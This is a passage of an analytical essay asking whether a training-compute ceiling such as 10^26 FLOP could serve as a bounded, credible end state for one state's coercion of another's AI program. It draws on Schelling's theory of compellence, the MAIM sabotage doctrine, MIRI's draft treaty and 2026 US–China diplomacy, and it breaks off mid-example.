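# Training-compute thresholds as the declared end state of coercion against an AI program

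## Training compute, coercion and the proposals that join them

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to produce an AI model. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Since 2023 governments have used such thresholds to decide which developers must report to them, and some writers on AI risk have proposed a ceiling that no developer anywhere may exceed, backed by sanctions or force. Strategists have also begun to discuss whether one state might threaten, sabotage or bomb another's AI program. A state that did so would have to tell its rival what would make it stop, and one possible condition is a ceiling on training compute, such as "no training run above 10^26 operations".

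### Training runs and how to count them

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. At the start of a training run, these numbers are more or less random. The developer feeds in text cut into word fragments (tokens), the model predicts each next token, and a program measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. This process runs through trillions of tokens on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The result is a file of parameters, which anyone who holds it can copy.

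Each step consists of additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation, and one such operation is a FLOP. For the usual kind of language model a rough count fits on one line:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters at work on each token and D the number of tokens. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work the error back through the model. Take DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model underneath the better-known DeepSeek-R1. Its developer reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put R1 at roughly 4 × 10^24, which is close, given that R1 needed further training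 on top. (They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, an American nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI.)

One can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they reached. An Nvidia H100, a standard training chip of recent years, peaks near 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If a run reaches 40% of that, 10,000 H100s need about 290 days to get to 10^26 FLOP, and 100,000 need about a month. Compute is appealing as something to limit partly because an outsider with decent information about chips and dates can estimate it without seeing the model.

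Why limit it at all? Because more compute has, fairly reliably, bought better models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted their prediction error L to the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is error that no amount of training removes, A and B are constants, and the exponents α and β came out near 0.34 and 0.28. If a developer divides compute sensibly between a bigger model and more data, the removable part of the error shrinks roughly as C^(−0.15), so ten times the compute takes away about 30% of it. That is a slow return, but a predictable one, and developers could budget for it before they bought the chips.

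But the formula gives only a model's average error in predicting text, and nobody has a dependable way to convert that into the ability to break into a computer network or design a pathogen. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and they set the limits in their proposal low for that reason.

Inference, or running a finished model, takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. A thousand-token reply from DeepSeek-V3 therefore takes around 7 × 10^13 FLOP, and the model's training run used as much compute as some 44 billion such replies. A ceiling on training compute does not limit inference, so existing models can still answer questions, write code or plan military logistics.

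Training and inference are harder to separate in practice than in the definition, since the same chips do both. Since OpenAI's o-series, developers have also raised performance by letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Training now includes long stretches in which the model attempts problems and a program grades the attempts, which looks much like inference to an outside observer. Scher and colleagues treat the rise of inference as an early sign that capability may come to depend less on huge training runs. They also warn that once a model exists that could do catastrophic harm merely by running, inference will need controls as well as training.

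### Deterrence and compellence

The economist Thomas Schelling drew the distinction that most writers on coercion still use. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep another party from doing something, as when a state stations troops on its border and warns its neighbour that an invasion will mean war. Compellence is the use of threats or force to make another party do something, or stop what it is already doing. The United States used compellence in October 1962, when it imposed a naval blockade on Cuba and demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles.

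The practical difference is mostly in timing and in who has to act. A state that deters can set a limit and wait, since its rival complies by not crossing it. To compel, a state has to set a deadline, keep up the pressure until the rival acts, and explain which act would be enough. In the Cuban case, that act was the removal of missiles, which American aircraft could photograph and count as they left.

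A training-compute threshold could serve as a red line, which triggers a response when crossed, or as an end state, the condition a rival must meet for the coercion to end. "Do not train above 10^26 FLOP" is a deterrent threat if it is announced before the rival begins a large run, and the threshold is then a red line. If the rival is halfway through such a run or has finished one, the same demand is compellent. It now means "halt, and stay below", and the threshold describes an end state. Writers on AI coercion have written a lot about red lines and much less about end states.

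### Sabotage as a strategy

The best-known theory of coercion over AI is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, introduced it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from what rivals stand to lose if one state races toward AI far beyond human ability. If that state builds the system and keeps control of it, it may be able to disarm or dominate everyone else. If it builds the system and loses control, every country is in danger, including those that took no part. Either outcome gives rivals a reason to stop the project before it finishes. They also have the means, since a large AI project depends on data centers, power supplies and staff that spies can find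 and saboteurs can reach. Each state can work this out about the others, so none should expect an open bid for dominance to succeed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that the leading AI powers are already in this position, whether or not those powers have announced it.

MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less closely than its name suggests. Unlike mutual assured destruction, which relies on retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on prevention, so someone must act before the feared system is finished, while its danger is still a forecast.

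The means of action form an escalation ladder. The lowest rung is espionage, to learn what the rival is building. The second is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers corrupt a training run so that it fails without an obvious culprit. The third is open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that feed them, and the fourth is physical strikes on the data centers. Beyond these, a state might threaten things the rival values that are unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that strikes would usually be unnecessary because the lower rungs would suffice.

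The steps for moving up the escalation ladder are fairly well specified. The trigger is a rival's aggressive or "destabilizing" bid for AI dominance, which is a judgement about purpose and consequences, and two governments could disagree in good faith about the same new data center. Some vagueness may help a deterrent threat, because a cautious rival will stay well short of a limit it cannot identify. It is harder to see how vagueness helps once sabotage has begun. A government whose training runs keep failing needs to know what it could do to end the sabotage, and the word "destabilizing" gives it little guidance.

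### A ceiling with force behind it

The people who brought compute ceilings into the discussion wanted to stop AI development everywhere, for reasons that had little to do with the balance between states. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Under his proposal, governments would cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system, with no exemption for their own militaries, and lower the cap over the years as training methods improved. They would also track chip sales. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, Yudkowsky wanted the members to be willing to destroy it by airstrike, and to fear a war between nations less than a breach of the moratorium.

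Yudkowsky's proposed cap on training compute applies to everyone, but the airstrike, which drew most of the attention, would be a response to the construction of a cluster, which could in principle be used only for inference. He did not need to say what a country under attack might do to end it, because the proposal aimed to have no such clusters outside the agreement.

The MIRI draft of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, puts the idea into treaty language. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, supervise smaller ones down to 10^22, locate the world's AI chips and monitor their use. If a state or group kept pursuing superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task, members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions. They could then turn to other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede"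 the work, a phrase broad enough to cover sabotage and perhaps more forceful action.

The draft is an awkward model for a war aim for two reasons. First, it pairs the ceiling with a ban on some AI research, because Scher and colleagues think that a limit on compute alone would let capability grow through better algorithms. A coercer who demanded only the ceiling would therefore be asking for less than they consider sufficient. Second, the restrictions are meant to last until the danger has passed, possibly for decades. One condition for lifting them is that alignment research (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) has had years of proven success. Parties to a treaty might accept this in exchange for the same restraint from everyone else, whereas a state that gives way under bombardment would be accepting it to stop the attack.

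### What governments had said by late 2026

No government appears to have declared a compute ceiling as a coercive demand. Governments that have written FLOP thresholds into rules have used them to impose obligations on their own developers. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on training runs above 10^26 operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. American controls on chip exports to China are closer to coercion because they limit the compute a rival can assemble, but the United States has not named a level of Chinese training compute at which it would lift them.

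The US and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. In September the two governments agreed on an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and the White House announced that both would call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Accounts of what they agreed differ in wording. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses the phrase "minimum guardrails" and reports that Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi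 calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

The most specific commitment came out a day later, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The commitment covers only how AI is used, so a state could keep it and still train models of any size. The two sides still disagreed about compute. BigGo Finance noted that the United States had tightened its limits on advanced chip exports just before the meeting, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness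 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, listed AI chips and export controls among the remaining disputes.

Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, recommends that the United States hold a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene to keep China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at human level across a wide range of tasks. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published his report, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), on August 27. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes passages in which Stokes considers how a state that had fallen behind might sabotage the leading state's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, and highlights the line "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions."

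Some headlines went further than the recommendation, which was for an exercise to find out whether military strikes made sense. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) led with strikes, although the summary beneath it mentioned espionage and cyber options. Hu Xijin, a former chief editor in China's state media, responded that if the United States struck Chinese data centers, China would fire missiles at the American mainland, according to the Taiwanese news site SETN's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」*. Hu holds no government post, and no serving official on either side appears to have publicly urged such planning.

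Stokes's exercise centers on AGI and gives no FLOP figure, and CNAS acknowledges that the arrival of AGI might be "neither discrete nor observable". That would make it hard to use as a trigger for a strike and even harder to use as a condition for stopping one. Stokes asks Washington to track the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds. Training compute would be an obvious input to track, but it would serve as a warning to the Americans, not as a guide for Beijing on how to call off an attack.

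Strikes on data centers have already happened. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East during the war with the United States and Israel, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. Iranian state media justified the attack on the Bahrain facility by saying that it supported American military and intelligence operations. The strikes were not over AI training, and Iran made no demand about AI. *Data Center Warfare*, an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, predicts that the very large campuses now under construction will become high-value targets in future wars.

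The elements of a coercive demand based on training compute therefore already exist, but in separate proposals. One offers a theory of sabotage without a numerical limit, another sets a numerical limit in a treaty that nobody has signed, and a third suggests rehearsing intervention against a capability that might be hard to recognise. Nobody in office has combined them into a demand, or asked whether it could be clear, checkable and limited enough for its target to accept. It is therefore still an open question whether, if a state did coerce a rival over AI, both sides could use a FLOP threshold to judge when to stop.

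## What makes a war aim bounded and credible

A figure such as 10^26 FLOP can serve four purposes. It can be a regulatory threshold, which triggers duties such as reporting but does not forbid a training run. It can be a treaty limit, which states accept because others accept it too. In a threat, it can be a red line, which triggers coercion when crossed, or an end state, which stops the coercion when reached.

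An end state is a condition that the coercer announces and the target can choose to meet, and the coercer promises to end the coercion once it is met. Suppose a government privately plans to bomb a rival's data centers until it has set the rival back three years. The government will know when to stop, but its goal is not an end state because nothing the rival does will end the bombing sooner. Some end states are unbounded. A target can meet a demand for unconditional surrender, for example, but it cannot know beforehand how much it will give up by doing so.

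The four uses of a threshold differ most clearly when someone wants to change the number. A regulator can amend its rule. Scher and colleagues let the parties to their draft treaty adjust the thresholds after it takes effect. A state that relies on deterrence can redraw its red line if it warns the rival in time, though doing so makes the line less clear. But a coercer who demands 10^26, gets it and then demands 10^25 has gone back on the deal.

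### Why a coercer must name a stopping point

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling explains why compellence needs a stated stopping point much more than deterrence does. Troops dug in along a border show by their position what they are defending. When troops advance to make the other side pull back, their movement shows only a direction, so the coercer must also say how far the other side has to withdraw.

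Some demands have an obvious limit. A state that wants a rival to stop spy flights over its territory wants no flights at all, and both sides know what counts as a flight. Schelling contrasts this with support for an insurgency, where even "none at all" is unclear because the activity is so varied and hard to observe. AI training shares features with both cases. A run on a large cluster is a fairly distinct event, but no government could easily agree to stop all training, since that would include training for spam filters and weather forecasts, and any lesser demand has to specify an amount.

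A threat also has to leave the target a choice. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the listener believes that standing still is safe. So the coercer must be able to stop once the target complies, and the timing must fit the demand. Schelling's example of a poor fit is a six-week bombing campaign against North Vietnam that would stop once the Vietcong had been quiet for six months. A compute ceiling has a similar problem, because a government can halt a training run in an afternoon but complies with the ceiling only by staying under it for years. When compliance has to last, Schelling thought the coercer would need a pledge, a hostage or the ability to attack again. When the British bombed the villages of rebellious Arab tribes, their terms included hostages, partly so that they could enforce the settlement later without more bombing.

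A named stopping point also restrains the coercer. Any campaign brings surprises that tempt the coercer to revise its aims partway through. Schelling imagines the Americans deciding, once the missiles had left Cuba, to continue the blockade until the antiaircraft batteries were gone too.

He also separates demands for an act from demands for a result. Over Cuba, Washington demanded an act that Moscow could plainly order. In Vietnam it may have wanted a result, a weaker Vietcong, without knowing which kinds of help from the North mattered most. Results are harder to judge, since a target may try and fail, or succeed without trying. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that under MAIM, too, the threatening state must demand something in return for holding back, such as a halt to a project or more information about it. Both examples are acts, whereas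 "do not become dangerous" would be a demand for a result.

### Round numbers and rivers

No engineer could defend 10^26 as a better threshold than, say, 7 × 10^25. But 10^26 is a round number, and Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, found that people who had to coordinate without communicating tended to pick conspicuous options. When he asked people to name the same sum of money as one another, all but three named a power of ten. When he asked 40 people to claim a share of $100, knowing that they and an unseen partner would get nothing if their claims totaled more than that, 36 claimed exactly half.

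In one puzzle that was closer to war, two commanders each had to order troops to a line on a map without talking to each other. Their troops would clash if the lines overlapped or left a gap. About three-fifths of the players drew their line along the river. The rest could have formed 56 opposing pairs, and only one of those pairs would have avoided a clash.

Schelling's explanation is that each side tries to guess where the other expects it to stop. A feature that both notice, now usually called a focal point, settles the matter even if it is arbitrary or favours one side. An army that retreats to a river can expect its enemy to believe it will stand there, but one that retreats a mile beyond has no obvious place left to hold. Likewise, a negotiator who comes down from 60% to 50% can hold firm there, but at 49% the other party will expect further concessions. Focal points matter more in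 war than in ordinary diplomacy because enemies communicate largely by what they do. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), a blog's selection of passages from *Arms and Influence*, includes Schelling's remark that such bargaining leaves little room for fine print. He adds that lines of latitude can serve as arbitrary boundaries in war because they are on everybody's map.

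A power of ten that already appears in regulations could serve as a focal point because all sides already know it. But Schelling requires a focal point to be unique. A couple who lose each other in a department store cannot meet at the lost and found if the store has several. Compute has at least three candidates, since the European, American and MIRI thresholds are each at a different power of ten.

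Schelling also thought that the limits which hold in war tend to differ from their alternatives in kind. The armies of the Second World War managed to fight without gas, but a limit of "some gas" would have raised questions about how much and against whom, which he doubted the two sides could have settled by guesswork. A training run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP differs only in degree from one of 0.9 × 10^26, and nobody could tell from the finished models which run had produced which. A compute ceiling therefore looks more like the 38th parallel in Korea than like a river. The parallel did become a focus for stalemate, so an arbitrary line can work, although it has no natural feature to mark it.

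### Six tests

These arguments yield six tests for any demand meant to end coercion.

1. The target can tell what is asked. Otherwise it cannot comply even if it wants to.
2. Meeting the demand removes the danger. If the danger remains, so does the coercer's reason to attack.
3. It goes on doing so over time. A demand that buys one safe year leads to a second campaign.
4. The coercer can check compliance, and so knows when to stop.
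5. Complying leaves the target better off than resisting.
6. The coercer would stop, and the target believes that it would.

A little arithmetic connects the last two. Let A be what an unrestricted AI program is worth to the target, B what the program is worth under the demand, and H the cost of giving way in public. Let D be the damage that further coercion would do, and q the probability, in the target's eyes, that the coercer will stop if it complies. Resisting is then worth A − D, and complying is worth B − H − (1 − q)D. The target does better by complying if

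qD > (A − B) + H

If the target thinks there is a 50% chance that the coercer will stop if it complies, the threatened damage has to be twice as great as it would be with full trust, and no threat is large enough if the target is certain the coercer won't stop.

The formula also helps assess an objection to MAIM from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote them as saying that halting AI development would be about as bad for a state as being attacked, since it loses the program either way. If the coercer demands a complete halt, B is zero. An attack confined to the program cannot do more damage than A, so the left side of the formula never exceeds A, while the right side is A + H. The demand therefore fails even if the target trusts the coercer completely. The best argument for bounding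 the demand is that a ceiling leaves the target with a program worth keeping.

The coercer could instead raise D by attacking things other than AI, but this would obscure what the dispute is about. Schelling illustrates the problem with air traffic to Berlin in the Cold War. If the Soviets harassed aircraft in the Berlin corridor, they would show that flights over the pole were not at issue. If they harassed polar flights to punish flights to Berlin, the airline would wonder what else they wanted. Similarly, a state that damages a data center to enforce a compute ceiling makes the extent of the dispute fairly plain. If it damages a port for the same purpose, the target can't easily tell how far the dispute extends and may well lower its estimate of q.

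### From deterring a rival to ending the coercion

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (April 2025) is the nearest existing checklist, with seven conditions for successful deterrence. The rival must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the red line. The deterrer must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. Both its ability and its will to carry out the threat must be credible. The threatened harm must outweigh what the rival stands to gain, and the rival must take such harms and gains into account when it decides.

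MIRI concluded that MAIM falls short, above all on red lines. Hendrycks had given fully automated AI research as an example of a red line, and MIRI replied that a state that waited for it would be reacting at the last possible moment. MIRI recommended earlier red lines that outsiders can observe, such as advanced chip manufacturing or the concentration of computing power in data centers. A limit on training compute is a similar kind of red line.

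Several of the conditions for a deterrence threshold also apply to an end state, but mistakes have different consequences. MIRI requires that no rival be able to reach the danger without crossing the line, which implies that a rival that stays below the line is harmless. An end state needs the same guarantee. A deterrer that has set its line too high can announce a lower one before the rival reaches it. But a coercer that has promised to stop once the rival keeps its training runs below 10^26 FLOP, and then learns of a dangerous model trained with a tenth of that compute, must either break its promise or accept the model.

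A deterrer that is unsure whether a violation has occurred will often do nothing. Once attacks have begun, however, uncertainty is a reason to continue them, and the target must prove that no forbidden training run is under way anywhere on its territory.

Credibility changes the most. A state that has just wrecked a data center has removed most doubts about its capability and will to attack. Its rival still doubts whether it will stop, and a reputation for ruthlessness makes that harder to believe. MIRI's seven conditions don't cover the credibility of a promise to stop, or the requirement that the demand keep working for years. They are conditions for preventing an act, and a deterrer keeps its side of the bargain by not attacking.

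### Two demands compared

Suppose a state has corrupted two of a rival's training runs and cut the power to the rival's largest data center. It now tells the rival what would make it stop. It could demand "stop seeking superintelligence" or "no training run above 10^26 FLOP". At first sight, the two demands compare as follows.

| Test | "Stop seeking superintelligence" | "No run above 10^26 FLOP" |
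|---|---|---|
| The target can tell what is asked | No | Mostly |
| Meeting the demand removes the danger | Yes, if superintelligence is the danger | Unknown |
| It goes on doing so | Yes | Probably not |
| The coercer can check compliance | Hardly | Perhaps |
| Complying beats resisting | Doubtful | More likely |
| The coercer would stop, and the target believes it | Doubtful | Open |

One problem with the first message is that its terms are vague. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage, formerly a policy lead at OpenAI, complains that "AGI" and "superintelligence" mean too many different things to be clearly useful. "Seeking" is also hard to pin down because it refers to a purpose. MIRI points out that AI capabilities tend to advance together, so a model built to be the best at programming will probably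 also be better at AI research. If a government whose companies were training such a model denied that it was seeking superintelligence, both the denial and the attacker's disbelief could be sincere. The attacker could then keep finding evidence of seeking for as long as it liked, and the target would know this when deciding whether to comply.

The second message is a demand for an act. Lawyers and engineers would have to settle what counts as one run, but a government could order its developers to stay below the figure and expect them to understand the order. The country would keep its existing models, inference and smaller training runs, so B in the formula is well above zero. Large clusters are also hard to hide, though an outsider who can see one still has to find out what its chips are doing.

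The threshold's weakness is that no one has shown that models trained below 10^26 FLOP are safe, and its link to the danger is likely to get weaker. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that favours deterrence over racing, argues that deterrence can slow AI but is unlikely to halt it for good. As algorithms and hardware improve and developers learn to spread training over many sites, they will eventually be able to pass the current frontier without big data centers. A coercer who accepted the ceiling might therefore regret it within a few years, and a target that foresaw this would have less reason to trust the coercer's promise to stop.

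A demand for "no superintelligence" names the danger but gives neither side a way to recognise compliance. Both sides could recognise compliance with a limit of 10^26 FLOP per training run, but that limit leaves other routes to superintelligence open. Combining the two demands does not obviously help. "No run above 10^26 FLOP, and no other route to superintelligence" covers more of the danger, but the vagueness of "superintelligence" again leaves the coercer free to continue the coercion.

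### Whether ambiguity helps

Hendrycks and Khoja would question whether a threat needs a numerical threshold. To critics who said that MAIM had no clear red lines, they replied that deterrence means shaping what a rival thinks it is risking, and that announcing a precise line in advance is only one way to do this. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have not said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also observe that much of the law relies on words such as "reasonable", and that tax law, which avoids such words, is unusually fragile. But they think a threat to act when a rival reaches "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone. They expect governments to clarify their red lines in continuing talks and, if the talks fail, through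 early acts of sabotage.

The argument for vagueness is fairly persuasive for triggers, although rivals may have had other reasons for leaving the grid alone. It applies poorly to end states. Vagueness works in the cyber case because a state loses little by not attacking American power stations. A government already under attack could play safe only by giving up more than the coercer may have wanted, perhaps all large training runs or the data centers themselves. A demand that can be met only in that way is no longer bounded. The government might instead decide that nothing it did would be enough, and fight on.

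The comparison with law has a similar gap, because a third-party judge settles legal disputes over what is reasonable, while in coercion the attacker decides whether the target has done enough. A government can learn from sabotage that it has crossed a line, but not what it must do to get back within it.

Two parts of the argument still hold. The remark about tax law applies to compute, since developers would plan around any published ceiling and some would stop at 9.9 × 10^25. Vagueness can also spare a government embarrassment. In early 1965 the press criticised President Johnson for not making clear what he wanted from North Vietnam. Schelling suggested that vague demands may be easier to accept, because if every journalist knows the terms, everyone will see the target submit. That is a reason to withhold the terms from the public, but the coercer could still give the target an exact figure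 in private. A state could also leave its trigger vague while specifying what would make it stop, so Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is compatible with the need for a definite end state. The talks they recommend would be the natural place to convey the figure, if the two governments were still talking.

### Standards agreed beforehand

A precise demand can still be hard to distinguish from aggression. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, Brundage fears that a state might attack a rival on incomplete information because it believes the rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Yet he also wants a coalition of states to be ready, in extreme cases, to threaten force against AI projects that pose a clear and imminent danger. He concedes that the distinction may look slight. In his view, the coalition's threat refers to well-defined safety and security standards that the target has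 violated, whereas the preemptive attack happens partly because no such standards exist. He recommends a range of responses, including tariffs and the loss of access to advanced chips, each with a specified trigger.

His distinction concerns what justifies a threat, but it also bears on how coercion ends. A state attacked for violating a standard can see that complying again is a way out, while a state attacked because its rival is afraid has no comparable remedy, since it cannot know what would calm the fear.

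A compute ceiling would only partly fit Brundage's scheme. His proposed standards cover human oversight of AI, protection of the most capable models against theft, and limits on AI's help with weapons of mass destruction. He treats compute mainly as a way to verify compliance and as something to withhold from violators. He also expects states to find common ground on the standards before anyone enforces them. If a government announced a ceiling of 10^26 on its own shortly before it began the sabotage, the standard would be well defined, but its rival would not have broken any rule it had accepted.

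Going back to a standard is also harder with AI than it was with missiles. Soviet ships could carry the missiles home from Cuba, but a country that has finished a training run above the threshold would still have the model even if it promised to stay below 10^26 FLOP from then on.

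## What the demand would have to say

The demand "No training run above 10^26 FLOP" does not specify which operations count or what happens to larger models that the company has already finished. An engineer who received it in the middle of a run would not know whether to switch off the machines. A usable demand has to settle such points, and most of the answers also change how much the target gives up.

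### The number

Governments have so far attached duties to compute thresholds and left the training itself legal. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, unless it can persuade the European Commission that the presumption is wrong. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and developers above it must publish safety information about their models and report critical incidents. President Biden's executive order, since rescinded, also used 10^26 and required developers above it to report to the federal government.

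Of these texts, only the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training above a threshold. It would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP, require supervision of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and forbid more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on any model that predates the treaty.

| Text | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it | Threshold as a share of the largest known run |
|---|---|---|---|
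| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Extra duties for the developer | about 1% |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publication and incident reports | about 10% |
| US order of 2023 (rescinded) | 10^26 | Reports to the government | about 10% |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring | about 0.001% |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^23 | Ban on further training of older models | about 0.01% |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Ban on training | about 0.1% |

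OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the largest known training run. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian version of a New York Times article, estimates that it took nearly 10^27 operations, more than fifty million times as many as GPT-1 in 2018. OpenAI does not publish the figure, but the hardware makes it plausible. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as calling it their first run on more than 100,000 chips. Chips of that generation peak at about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 of them would reach 10^27 operations in about four months.

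Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the compute used to train AI models, puts the record lower, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, though its data may not yet include Astra. On either figure, the leading developers are well past 10^26 FLOP. The first model in Epoch's data to pass that level was Grok-3, in February 2025.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that developers will have released about 77 models above 10^25 FLOP and 24 above 10^26 by the end of 2026. By the end of 2028, it forecasts 165 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 (45 to 148). Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. The forecasts agree fairly well, but they draw on the same Epoch database, and neither covers models that developers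 keep secret.

These forecasts imply that a regulator would have more paperwork each year, while the target of a coercive demand would have to give up more. If a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would rule out a handful of planned models this year and several dozen in two years' time, a government that accepted it as tolerable could find it restricting domestic industry more every year.

In a separate post, MIRI explains why its threshold is so much lower than any regulator's. It would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but it chose to limit training operations because anyone can calculate them in advance, while a developer finds out what a model can do only after training it, when containing it may no longer be possible. MIRI repeats the draft's admission that nobody knows how many operations a dangerous system would take, and adds that the usual scaling formulas cannot provide the number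 because they assume that algorithms and data quality stay fixed.

MIRI therefore calls its 10^24 threshold a gamble that this much compute, used with the methods known before the treaty, is too little for superintelligence. The 10^22 threshold is a second gamble, that illicit research after the treaty would not reduce the compute needed to that level. MIRI errs on the low side mainly because of this uncertainty. It also thinks that current models may be close to some dangerous abilities, and points out that AI companies can no longer rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. Finally, it expects any treaty to take a year or two to come into effect, and better methods developed in that time to make a 10^24 model more capable.

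The largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored, 16 H100s, needs about a week at full speed to reach 10^22 FLOP, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross that threshold by accident. The same cluster would need two years to reach 10^24, and MIRI thinks somebody might notice a run that long. A reader of the post suggested that regulators had chosen their higher thresholds for political feasibility rather than on the basis of a safety analysis. MIRI replied that it hoped to help fill that gap.

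A coercer faces the same uncertainty about the danger, but it must also get a hostile government to agree. A limit of 10^26 is probably the better starting point for a demand under threat, because it is familiar from regulation and lets the target keep much more of its AI program. It would also be easier to monitor, since MIRI concedes that a 10^26 run on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than a 10^24 run on 1,000.

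### Ceiling, freeze or rollback

How harsh the demand is depends on how the limit compares with the rival's largest training run so far. A limit above that run is a ceiling, and the rival complies by giving up plans to exceed it. A limit equal to that run is a freeze. A limit below that run is a rollback, and the rival has to train smaller models than it has already built.

A limit of 10^26 FLOP would require the United States in late 2026 to cut its largest training runs to about a tenth of their size. It is less clear whether China would have to cut back. In a list by Epoch AI that seems to date from mid-2025, the highest estimate for a Chinese model is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, for Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, so the limit would then have left China room to grow. If the largest Chinese runs have since grown fivefold a year, which Epoch gives as the general pace for frontier language models, they now exceed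 the limit. An American official who drafted the demand from the old list might think it moderate, while officials in Beijing read it as a demand to cut back.

A freeze is hard to put into numbers because the coercer must know the size of the rival's largest training run, which developers often keep secret. Epoch AI sometimes infers it from benchmark scores, but when it tested this method on models whose training compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large could easily turn an intended freeze into a rollback. The coercer could instead demand "no run larger than your largest so far", but then only the target would know the limit.

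The demand could also avoid a fixed number by tying the limit to the frontier. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that a steady 14 to 16 new models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest model to date. This stability would suit a regulator. But as a coercive demand, "never more than a tenth of our largest run" would keep the rival behind permanently, and the rival would have to take the coercer's word for the size of that run.

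A demand to undo an achievement is harder to meet than a demand to stop short of one. A government can shelve a plan quietly, and can even pretend it never had one. A rollback publicly takes something away from people who already have it, such as the companies that sell the larger models and the ministries that have built them into their work. It is also difficult to complete. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for limits below existing levels. That treaty named the warships its members had to scrap, and it is easy to see when a battleship is being dismantled. A government that deletes a model's parameters cannot show that it has no other copy, and its engineers still know how they made the model. The naval powers were also disarming together, which made the losses easier to defend at home.

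The target does better by complying when qD > (A − B) + H, and this condition shows how much the direction matters. In this example, an unrestricted program has a value A of 100, and the target sees an even chance that the coercer will stop, so q is 0.5. The other values below are invented, but their order is what one would expect.

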